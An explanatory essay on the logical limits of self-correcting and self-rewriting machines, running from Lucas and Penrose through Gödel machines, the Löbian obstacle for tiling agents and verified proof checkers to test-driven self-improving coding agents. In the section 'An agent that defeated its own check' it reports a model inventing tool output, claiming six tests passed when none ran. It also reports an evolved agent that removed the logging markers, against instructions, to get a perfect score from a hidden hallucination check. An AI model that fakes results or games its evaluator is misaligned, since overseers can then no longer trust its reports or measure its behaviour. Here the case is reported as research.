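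Either way, H fails to prove a true sentence which states that H has made up its mind about D.

A self-correcting machine that contains PA and stays consistent therefore can't do all three of these things: accept every true never-halts sentence, accept all the consequences of what it accepts, and settle every verdict. It can accept every true never-halts sentence and settle every verdict, as the first machine did, but then it will not accept all the consequences. If it accepts all the consequences as well as every true never-halts sentence, some verdicts will never settle. A machine can also accept all the consequences and settle every verdict, but it will then miss some true never-halts sentences.

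Godziszewski, who assumes that the human mind is a computing device, uses this result to explain why undecidable sentences are hard for us. He shows that if we add to PA only the never-halts sentences that it neither proves nor refutes, no program is correct in the limit about everything that follows from the resulting theory. He summarizes this by saying that undecidable sentences are not learnable by an algorithm. That goes too far, since the simple machine gets each of these sentences right individually, and his result only rules out a program that is correct in the limit about the whole theory.

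Jeroslow's theorem also strengthens Lucas's first objection to Rogers's machine. The machine goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, accepting each one unless it finds a contradiction with PA and the sentences accepted earlier in the order, in which case it accepts the negation. It changes each verdict only finitely often. If PA is consistent, the machine ends up with a consistent theory that decides every arithmetical sentence, which no formal system containing PA can do. But by Jeroslow's theorem, this theory omits a true never-halts sentence, so it must contain the negation. Lucas feared that the machine might adopt the wrong member of a pair, and the theorem shows that it must do so at least once, without ever detecting the error.

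### A machine that proves it will stay consistent

Lucas's second stop-rule resembles Feferman's 1960 description of PA's axioms, which includes an axiom only if it and all the earlier ones are jointly consistent. We can turn this description into a self-correcting machine that uses all the axioms while it searches for contradictions. If it finds that the first n axioms are inconsistent, it discards the nth and all later ones. If it then finds that the remaining axioms are also inconsistent, it discards more axioms in the same way.

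If PA is consistent, the machine never discards anything, and its theorems are just those of PA. PA proves that the machine will never settle on 0 = 1, so the machine proves this about itself. This doesn't contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because the theorem's third derivability condition, that whatever is provable is provably provable, fails when "provable" means "provable from axioms that the machine never discards". The first two conditions still hold, so if the third did too, the theorem would apply. To see why it fails, suppose that A follows from the first n axioms, and that these are consistent. To show that A is provable in the new sense, the machine has to show that these axioms are consistent, and for this it needs later axioms. PA can't prove that the machine won't have discarded those. *Peano's Smart Children* (1989), by the logician Albert Visser, studies the laws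 of provability for such systems, which have consistency built in.

Lucas held that a mind can properly assert its own consistency and that a consistent machine cannot. One of his reasons was that we can "decide to be consistent" by resolving to withdraw one side of any contradiction that appears. Feferman's machine follows the same policy and can prove that the policy works. But neither Lucas nor the machine can infer from the policy that the principles they rely on today will never need correcting, and Lucas needs to know something like that to assert G(T). The policy also doesn't correct errors that cause no contradiction. If PA is consistent, a machine that started with PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA) would never withdraw that axiom.

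The philosopher Martin Kaså has examined how far theories that change over time can establish their own consistency. In *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (2017), he uses a simple model in which a theory may lose axioms, gain new ones or even change its modes of reasoning, and asks what the model implies for the dispute over mechanism. The collection includes his 2012 paper on experimental logics, which discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Allen Hazen. The paper's abstract on PhilArchive describes experimental logics as "rather crude" representations of theories that evolve step by step. They are crude because Jeroslow's definition specifies when a machine accepts a justification, but not whether it has good reason to.

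### Penrose's learning robots

Penrose takes mistakes more seriously than Lucas did. He grants that mathematicians often make them, but holds that these can be corrected and that there is an ideal standard to measure them against. He applies this view to two famous errors. Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and part of it was used in the successful proof of 1976. Frege's inconsistent system was even more influential. Penrose asks how mathematicians could strive towards a standard beyond computation, and come close to it, if they were themselves only computational.

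The simple trial-and-error machine runs programs and detects when they halt. For any finite batch of never-halts sentences, it eventually has every verdict right, even though no program can list the true never-halts sentences without ever retracting one. Penrose would answer that mathematicians can normally tell, given time, whether an argument is correct, while the machine has no way to determine how close it is. But checking a fully written-out proof is mechanical. The difficulty is in knowing that the axioms are true, and mathematicians have no routine for that either.

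Penrose's main argument about errors concerns robots that learn mathematics. Their engineers use neural networks, random inputs, simulated surroundings and natural selection among the robots. The resulting programs may be far too complicated for anyone to understand, but the engineers know the training methods, and Penrose applies Gödel's reasoning to those. The robots put a star on assertions they regard as unassailable. A starred assertion may occasionally be wrong, so Penrose looks for computational safeguards that would remove the errors. He argues that only a finite number of assertions need checking. If the safeguards worked, the remaining assertions would come from a system that the robots could know to be sound, and they could then go beyond it. He says that only a "conspiracy" could prevent this, by stopping every computational procedure from removing the errors from a finite set.

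McDermott doubts that anything in human practice corresponds to the star. Publication doesn't, since Kempe's error went unnoticed for eleven years and some errors in journals for more than a century. Mathematicians also keep thinking after they reach a conclusion, where a theorem-proving program might stop, and they sometimes find that the conclusion was wrong.

One of Penrose's safeguards is to simulate every possible robot in every possible environment and follow the majority. McDermott objects that a robot might need colleagues to make progress, or might owe its interest in mathematics to a beloved teacher, so the simulation would have to include them too. It would then contain billions of copies of the universe, and even finding the mathematicians in them would be hard.

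McDermott then reconstructs the part of the argument he thinks works. Let Q be a program, possibly with random inputs, that outputs whether other programs halt and may revise its answers. Suppose that for questions of each size, a program can calculate a deadline such that any answer Q gives in the first half of the time allowed, and hasn't changed by the deadline, is right. McDermott imagines giving the mathematical community 500 years to answer a question of size 100 and another 500 to look for mistakes.

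We can use Q to build a program P that takes the number of any program as input. P gives Q every question up to a certain size c, collects the answers that have survived to the deadline, and derives their consequences. It halts if these imply that the given program never halts on its own number, so P is never wrong when it halts. P's text contains c only as a numeral, so its length grows much more slowly than c. For a large enough c, the question whether P halts on its own number is therefore smaller than c. By the reasoning of Penrose's first argument, P never halts on its own number, and Q never reliably outputs this answer.

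McDermott calls this ingenious, and accepts that every program with such deadlines misses some truth. But to see that truth, we would have to know that Q meets its deadlines whatever random inputs it receives, and he doubts that anyone could show this. Q would also be a simulation of a whole community of mathematicians and their surroundings, not the program of a single brilliant robot.

The trial-and-error machine corrects all its errors, but no program can calculate when it will have done so, because such a calculation could be used to determine which programs halt. Penrose is therefore wrong to think that correctable errors can only delay Gödel's conclusion, unless he can also show that a program can calculate when they will be corrected.

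A finite set of errors does not require a conspiracy either. McDermott notes that for statements up to any given length, there is a program that gets them all right, because it can contain a table of the answers. The right table exists, but the robots may be unable to tell which one it is. Penrose replied that McDermott had strayed from the point and had not answered Penrose's actual argument. He said he had left most of that argument out of the dialogue with the mad robot because it was long and because the robot's arrogance suited the story.

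In *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, Moravec (1995) rejects the idea of an error-free framework altogether. His review continues the dialogue, but his robot was only pretending to believe in such a framework. The robot argues that inconsistency can be useful as long as a reasoner keeps its conflicting beliefs separate. Its example is Herbert Gelernter's 1950s program for proving geometry theorems. The program first tested each statement by calculating lengths and angles in a diagram, and tried to prove it only if it passed. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths come out unequal, but the diagrams still made the program much more powerful.

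The example shows that an unreliable method can help find proofs. But by Moravec's description, the diagrams only determined which statements the program tried to prove. A rounding error could make it miss a theorem but could not make it prove a falsehood, so the part that asserted theorems could still have been an ordinary consistent system.

### How much of Lucas's claim survives

Jeroslow's theorem supports a good part of Lucas's argument. If a self-correcting machine contains PA, accepts the consequences of what it accepts, eventually stops changing its verdict on each sentence, and stays consistent, there is a true sentence of the form "this program never halts" that it does not end up accepting. But Lucas also claimed that we, from outside the machine, can see that the missing sentence is true.

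Someone who knows that a formal system T is consistent can write down G(T) and assert it. For a self-correcting machine H, the missing never-halts sentence states that H has settled its verdict on D by a particular time, and she can't work out that time just from knowing that H is consistent. She could assert D itself, which states only that such a time exists. To do so, she must know that H settles its verdicts and that those verdicts are true, because a machine that is merely consistent may settle on D by mistake.

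Any other method for finding a missing never-halts sentence will fail for some machines if a program can carry it out, even if we consider only machines that settle on nothing but truths. Suppose such a method worked for all of these machines. We could then build a machine R that contains its own text and applies the method to itself. R accepts PA and, if the method produces a never-halts sentence S, also accepts S and its consequences, but drops them if the program in S halts. If PA is sound, R settles only on truths, so the method should produce a true sentence S that R misses. But R never drops S if it is true, so R does not miss it, which contradicts the assumption that the method works for R.

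Lucas could win his game against ordinary formal systems by rote if someone guaranteed that each system was sound. The same guarantee doesn't let him beat self-correcting machines by rote if his replies have to be never-halts sentences. He could reply with D instead, but he would still depend on the guarantee. He could also say that he doesn't play by rote, but then he assumes that he can do something no program can.

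## Programs that rewrite themselves only when they have a proof

A self-correcting machine makes changes first and withdraws the ones that turn out badly. A more cautious program would change its own code only after proving that the change would be an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a program in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning program that steers a robot, and it may be rather bad at its job. The other searches for proofs in a formal system. Besides arithmetic and probability theory, the axioms of this system describe:

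- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions
- rewards and costs, and the utility that the machine should maximize, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life

The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule to earlier lines, so they cannot write an invalid one. Another instruction lets the machine read part of its own memory and add the contents to the proof as a theorem that records the time. Reading takes time, so if the machine starts reading four bits at step 7,770,000, the theorem might be that they were 1001 at step 7,775,555.

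The proof-writing programs can also propose a new program. The machine switches to it at time t if, early enough before t, it has proved a theorem of this form:

utility of switching to the new program at t > utility of carrying on as before at t

The new program may then overwrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher and its axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, pressing a lever always earns a reward, but the machine's problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

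"Carrying on as before" includes any better rewrite that the searcher would have found later, so a proof that switching now has the higher utility also shows that it isn't worth waiting for something better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem therefore describes every such rewrite as "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms are consistent. But the comparison covers only what this searcher would have gone on to find, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything.

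Consistency is also too weak an assumption. The axioms might include the false claim that pressing the lever brings a reward, without contradicting one another, and the machine would then prove that it should press the lever. If it later observed that no reward had arrived, its axioms and observations together would be inconsistent, and it could prove that any rewrite was an improvement. The arithmetic axioms can be false too. PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt. A machine with those axioms and no fixed limit on its lifetime could give up everything else to run the search if the reward for finishing it were large enough. So the axioms have to be true, at least in what they imply about the machine's future, and the machine has no proof that they are.

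The search is also very slow. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. A program of 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 50, gets about one part in 10³⁴. He shows that the search takes the best possible *order* of time, but this measure ignores constant factors, such as the factor of about 10³⁴ here. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the original searcher finds a proof that justifies the change.

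Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and he adds that without a proof, humans can't do much either. That is hard to square with how engineers work, since they improve programs all the time by testing them. (The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces proofs with tests.)

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber considers it a strength of his design that a proof in favour of a rewrite automatically covers every later rewrite the new program makes. But the proof must then show that those later rewrites will be good before anyone knows what they are. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that Löb's theorem makes this very difficult. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, so that the same pattern repeats.

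Suppose a program M controls the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. M reasons in a theory T, which contains arithmetic and facts about the river. M performs an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action achieves G. Its programmers offer it a successor M′, which follows the same rule with the same theory but searches for proofs much faster. Let A(b) be the sentence "if M′ performs action b, then G", and let □ mean "T proves", as before.

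1. M can read the code of M′. So T proves that if M′ performs b, then □A(b).
2. M needs a proof that installing M′ achieves G. It supposes that it has installed M′ and that M′ performs b. By step 1, □A(b).
3. If M could get from □A(b) to A(b), it could conclude G, and it would be allowed to install M′.
4. To do this for whatever b the successor chooses, M needs the principle that whatever T proves about actions is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □A(b) → A(b) only if it already proves A(b).

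So unless M has other information about M′, it must itself prove that each action M′ might take would be safe. M would have to do its successor's reasoning in advance, which would leave little point in having a faster successor. The same problem arises if M′ is an exact copy of M.

A Gödel machine has a slightly easier task because it only has to compare two futures. Schmidhuber mentions a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, and the machine might well prove that the time saved justifies the rewrite. But a faster searcher may also find rewrites the old one would never have reached. To show that these will do no harm, the machine would have to assume that proofs it hasn't seen yet are sound.

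M might instead act on conditional proofs, such as "if whatever T proves about actions is true, then this action achieves G". It could then approve M′, which acts only on unconditional proofs. But M would in effect be using a stronger theory, T plus the principle that T's theorems about actions are true. To approve a successor that also acted on conditional proofs, M would need the same principle for the stronger theory.

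### Counting down from T₃

T₀ is the original theory, and T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves about actions is true. T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and T₃ adds it for T₂. If T₀ is sound, so are the others.

An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ proves that the successor's proofs are right. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve another that uses T₀, so the sequence ends after three rewrites.

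The loss of strength hardly matters for a dam, since nobody needs Con(T₂) to decide how far to open a gate. But the program eventually runs out of levels. If it starts with T₁₀₀₀ and improves itself a hundred times a day, it will be stuck after ten days. Using infinite ordinals doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent that starts with the combined theory T_ω can choose a first successor that uses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but after that it has to count down.

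### An endless chain, and how to avoid procrastination

Theories can form an endless chain in which each proves the next one trustworthy, if they don't have to be sound. Let Sₙ be PA plus the principle "if no number up to n codes a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true". If set theory is consistent, each Sₙ can verify the "if" part by calculation and so prove that Sₙ₊₁ is trustworthy.

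All these theories are then consistent, but each proves the false statement that set theory is inconsistent. This happens because a variant of the second incompleteness theorem shows that the theories would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, and each Sₙ can reproduce this reasoning.

In the procrastination paradox, a button must eventually be pressed, and each agent can either press it, which takes a little effort, or leave it to its successor. Agent n reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button will eventually be pressed, and that such proofs are right, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent does the same, and nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive designs in their logical model either fall into this paradox or run into the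 Löbian obstacle, which prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

*Vingean Reflection* discusses what an agent needs in order to reason reliably about successors much smarter than itself. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much smarter than he was. An agent likewise can't predict what a smarter successor will do, and must rely on general facts about how the successor chooses.

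Fallenstein and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, worked on a partial solution called parametric polymorphism. Add to T a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified natural number, and call the new theory T_κ. For each formula φ, it has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

If T is sound, these axioms are true for every value of κ. They are vacuously true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of n, which is what the axioms mean when κ is n + 1. T_κ also proves that if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent. Gödel's theorem allows this because T_κ does not prove that κ > 0.

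The dam program now needs a proof in T_κ that its action will cause no overflow for κ steps. Suppose it can prove directly that the dam will not overflow during the one step it takes to install M′, which uses the same theory and the same rule.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, M′ will act only if T_κ proves that its action is safe for κ steps.
3. By the new axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
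4. With the step already taken, that makes κ steps, so the program may install M′.

M′ can approve its own successor in the same way, and no theory gets weaker. Since κ can be any number, the reservoir never overflows, provided that T's statements about the river are true. The method works for goals whose failure would show up at a definite time. It doesn't work for "press the button eventually", because no finite number of steps without a press counts as failure. Adding a deadline, such as "press the button within 30 days", makes the method work and stops the agents from putting the task off forever.

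### Weaver's assertible sentences

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) lets the agent claim that its theorems are assertible, which is weaker than claiming that they are true. He adds a symbol for "is assertible", which means roughly that a perfect rational justification for the sentence exists. One may infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. If every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is assertible, then so is "for every n, A(n)".

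Weaver also gives up the law that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. With that law, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would make a contradiction assertible.

When he adds all this to PA, along with an axiom that the other axioms are assertible, the resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot then infer that it *is* consistent.

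Weaver then adds a rule that if A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. Suppose that an agent builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the rule lets the agent act on the report without first fetching the proof and checking every line. The agent can also act when it has proved only "either A, or A is provable", which may not be enough to prove A.

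The repair still depends on a sound starting system. Weaver points out that if one starts with PA plus ¬Con(PA), 0 = 1 becomes assertible, and so does every sentence that could permit an action.

Delegating actions is harder than accepting theorems, because the agent must approve all its successor's future judgements at once. Weaver's solution uses constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each 1 greater than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible that …). The second agent must prove the same with κ₂ in place of κ₁, so each handover uses up one level.

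No ordinary numbers can go down forever like this. But any finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list introduces no contradiction. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one. Even with this solution, the agent proves only that the goal is assertible many times over, not that it will achieve the goal. More practically, he suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, perhaps by restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

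### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that doesn't demand certainty can avoid Löb's theorem, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013. That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Where P(A) is the probability of A, their principle is:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

Here a and b are any fractions. As an example of self-reference, suppose a sentence D is true exactly if P(D) < ½. If P(D) were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to D, which is a contradiction. If P(D) were above ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 0 to D, which is also a contradiction. So P(D) must be exactly ½. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(D) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around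 ½, but only probability ½ to P(D) being below ½.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. However, the proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not how to compute them. Fallenstein also found that an agent based on this logic can still procrastinate forever.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a reasonable system should be able to adopt, without contradiction, the principle that whatever it proves has probability 1. Because probability 1 is weaker than truth, such a system would endorse its own theorems without claiming that they are all true.

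In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm called logical induction. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, which can be thought of as prices for bets. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter account.

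According to the self-trust theorem, such a program comes to trust its future probabilities. Roughly, if it assumes that it will give a sentence a probability above 90% next year, it gives that sentence at least 90% now. For any computable limit on proof length, however generous, it also becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction within that limit. But its probability for Con(PA) itself never approaches 1.

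This resembles mathematicians' confidence in PA. But the theorems describe long-run behavior, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the method is far too slow for practical use. Trusting a successor's opinion also differs from letting it act, because its actions may affect the facts that the opinion is about. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a follow-up called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

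### Later work on successors

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the tiling problem as part of the wider problem of ensuring that a more powerful successor will pursue its predecessor's goals. A successor can fail to do so without being malicious. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to Armstrong's observation, which had not come with a positive result, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties when they modify themselves. These agents need only expect, not prove, that a change is for the best.

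Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs in 2016, so a length limit doesn't automatically remove the obstacle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem exactly how long the shortest proof of A might have to be when "if T proves A, then A" has a proof of k symbols.

Other recent work concerns the test a program applies before accepting a change. Suppose a test always answers yes or no when asked whether a proposed program would be an improvement. By the recursion theorem, someone can write a program that applies the test to its own text, then works badly if the answer is yes and well if it is no, so the test is wrong about that program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses similar self-referential constructions to study what a program can verify about its own modifications. Schmidhuber had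 already replied to a related worry by arguing that such results concern unlimited domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares proof with statistical screening. A screening test sometimes lets a harmful change through, so over an endless series of changes, the total risk stays finite only if the test keeps getting stricter. The paper argues that, for a broad class of limits on the risk, the test then accepts too few good changes for the system to keep improving. A verifier that requires proof can keep accepting good changes at a steady rate. This advantage depends on the verifier's axioms being true and on proofs being available.

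The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when a system revises its own method of improvement, guarantees about the old method have to be checked again. It leaves open how such guarantees could hold through a long series of revisions when the system is based on language models.

### Proof checkers that verify their successors

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the Löbian obstacle prevents a program from fully certifying its successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. The obstacle does stop a program from proving that a successor with the same theory reaches only true conclusions. But the program can still prove that its successor will accept only what the original program could have proved, and working software does this.

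Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his 2009 dissertation. It starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps. Ten further checkers lead up to Level 11, which accepts proofs in much larger steps. Before Milawa replaces one checker with another, the current checker has to accept a proof of this claim:

if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then A has a Level 1 proof

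The claim is about what is provable rather than what is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. Milawa becomes much more efficient without gaining any theorems, and it can repeat the process without using up a stock of stronger theories.

The replacement still depends on the outside assumption that Milawa's logic never proves that a proof exists when there is none. A prover of the same design that used PA plus ¬Con(PA) would prove that every sentence has a proof in its logic. It could therefore "verify" a new checker that accepted anything, and after the switch it would accept 0 = 1.

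Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core program, about 2,000 lines of code, follows that logic. They connected these proofs to a verified implementation of the programming language, so the final theorem covers the machine code and shows that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on that implementation. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorems because HOL4 uses higher-order logic, which is stronger than Milawa's logic. But one has to trust HOL4 and its description of the processor.

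Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied a similar idea to HOL itself in 2015. They implemented the principle "if A is provable in HOL, then A" inside HOL4, on the assumption that a certain very large infinite set exists. Given such a set, one can build a model of HOL within HOL and show that everything provable is true in the model and that A means the same inside the model as outside. HOL cannot prove that the set exists, so a stronger theory is again being used to justify a weaker one, as with T₁ and T₀. With an infinite series of such assumptions, they also implemented a form of polymorphism meant for programs that replace themselves.

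A proof of this kind cannot show that the program's goal is worthwhile. Kumar told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that people can mostly work on the technical problems without first deciding what is morally right.

Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro described in 2024, is a proof checker for the prover Lean, written in Lean. It can recheck Lean's large mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original checker. Carneiro had also begun, but not finished, a proof in Lean that the checker follows Lean's rules. Such a proof would rule out programming errors, but it would not show that the rules are sound. Carneiro had argued for their soundness in 2019, using set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets.

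In 2020, a team working on the prover Coq used Coq to verify a checker for most of its core logic. They relied on an explicit outside assumption, an axiom that computations in that logic always finish. The axiom implies that the logic is consistent, so they could not have expected Coq to prove it.

### The same obstacle for people

The Löbian obstacle can apply to a person too, because its derivation doesn't use the fact that M is a machine. Suppose a hydrologist takes over the dam and resolves to move a gate only when T proves that doing so is safe. She wants to hand over to a colleague who has made the same resolution. To approve this by her own standard, she needs a proof in T that whatever T proves about the gates is true. No such proof exists if T is consistent and leaves any question about the gates undecided. For the same reason, she can't even approve leaving the decision to herself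 tomorrow.

Reinhardt had to keep self-referential sentences out of his logic of "I know". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the same problem with self-reference in the standard logics of knowledge and belief to Löb's theorem and proposes two weaker logics that avoid it.

A real hydrologist would check her colleague's training and record and then hand over to him or her without insisting on a proof. A programmer can drop that requirement from M as well. The programmer could also let M make Lucas's act of faith by adding the axiom "whatever T proves about actions is true", but M would need another axiom to hand over to a successor that also had this one.

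People seldom notice this regress, perhaps because they have no complete list of the principles they reason by. M has access to its successor's theory, so it can write down exactly which principle it is missing. The hydrologist could not state, let alone prove, the corresponding principle for everything she and her colleague believe.

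## AI systems that revise themselves by testing

Today's self-rewriting programs keep a change if the new version scores better on a test. They don't have to prove the change sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Such a program can accept a successor that uses a stronger theory, or one that follows no theory at all, but its only evidence about the successor is the test result.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

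Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement for proofs. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests might improve a coding program or merely interfere with its work, depending on how its language model was trained.

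Their system produces coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus Python code that determines which tools the model has and how it goes about a task. The language model itself never changes, so an agent that rewrites itself rewrites only the Python code. The first agent can do little more than run commands and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
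2. Analyse the logs of the parent's test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent write the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, and otherwise discard it.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. Two such agents were ancestors of the best agent, so a system that kept only improvements would have lost the lineage that led to the best agent.

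The tests came from SWE-bench, a collection of reported problems to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. The changes were the sort a programmer might make. For example, agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

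Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller sample, on which the first agent solved 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

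In one version of the experiment, the first agent made every change, so no agent could use its own improvements to make further ones. This version still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. So most of the gain came from trying many changes and keeping a record, and less came from agents becoming better at rewriting themselves. The exact proportion is uncertain because one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and the team reports repeat runs only on Polyglot.

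Some of the improvements carried over to other settings. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot hardly improved other models' scores on that benchmark, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

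SWE-bench has since turned out to be a poor measure, including SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset used in the experiments. OpenAI audited 138 of the subset's problems, chosen because models often failed them, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Neither fault easily explains a rise from 20% to 50%, since the language model and the tests stayed the same. But better tools may have helped the model use solutions it remembered, so the rise may overstate how much the agents improved at unfamiliar work. Their improvement on Polyglot is some evidence that they did get better at such work.

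### An agent that defeated its own check

The same team also tried to fix a fault in the language model. When the model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

The researchers had the agents' code add markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this, and hid the scoring code from the agents.

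Agent 114 achieved a perfect score after only two changes in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The scoring code therefore found no markers and missed the results that the model was still inventing. Agent 96 scored only 1.67, but it did reduce the problem of invented results.

A test has to measure the right thing, just as a Gödel machine's axioms have to be true. The agents could change almost everything about how they worked, but not the standard for judging the changes, so they had no way to discover that it was faulty, and the researchers found the fault by reading the code.

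### Successors

The Darwin machine chooses parents partly by their own scores, but an agent that scores well may have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts the successes and failures of an agent's whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It favours families with a high success rate when choosing which agent should produce the next version. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this family measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The real system has only an estimate from its tests, so the theorem doesn't make its changes provably good.

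Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed how agents learn from their failures. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of one failed task. The Mendel machine can also show it several of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. They compared it with the Huxley machine, using the same language model, the same first agent and 200 test runs each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both started at 68.3%; the Huxley machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel machine 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The difference was much larger on 60 Polyglot tasks, where both started at 50.8% and the Huxley machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel machine 93.2%.

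Liu and colleagues then took the agents evolved on Polyglot and tried them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. The initial agent solved 16.7% of these tasks, the Mendel machine's agent solved 26.7%, and the Huxley machine's agent solved only 13.3%. The Huxley machine's changes had therefore raised the score on one test and lowered it on another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeat runs and that nothing guarantees an individual edit is correct.

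In all these systems, part of the procedure for making changes is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes more of it editable by combining the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes in a single program, which can rewrite the way it rewrites itself. In experiments, the program added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. These helped when the researchers moved it from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading mathematics. The program could not change the tests or, in the main experiments, the method for choosing which earlier versions to modify. The researchers say the results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

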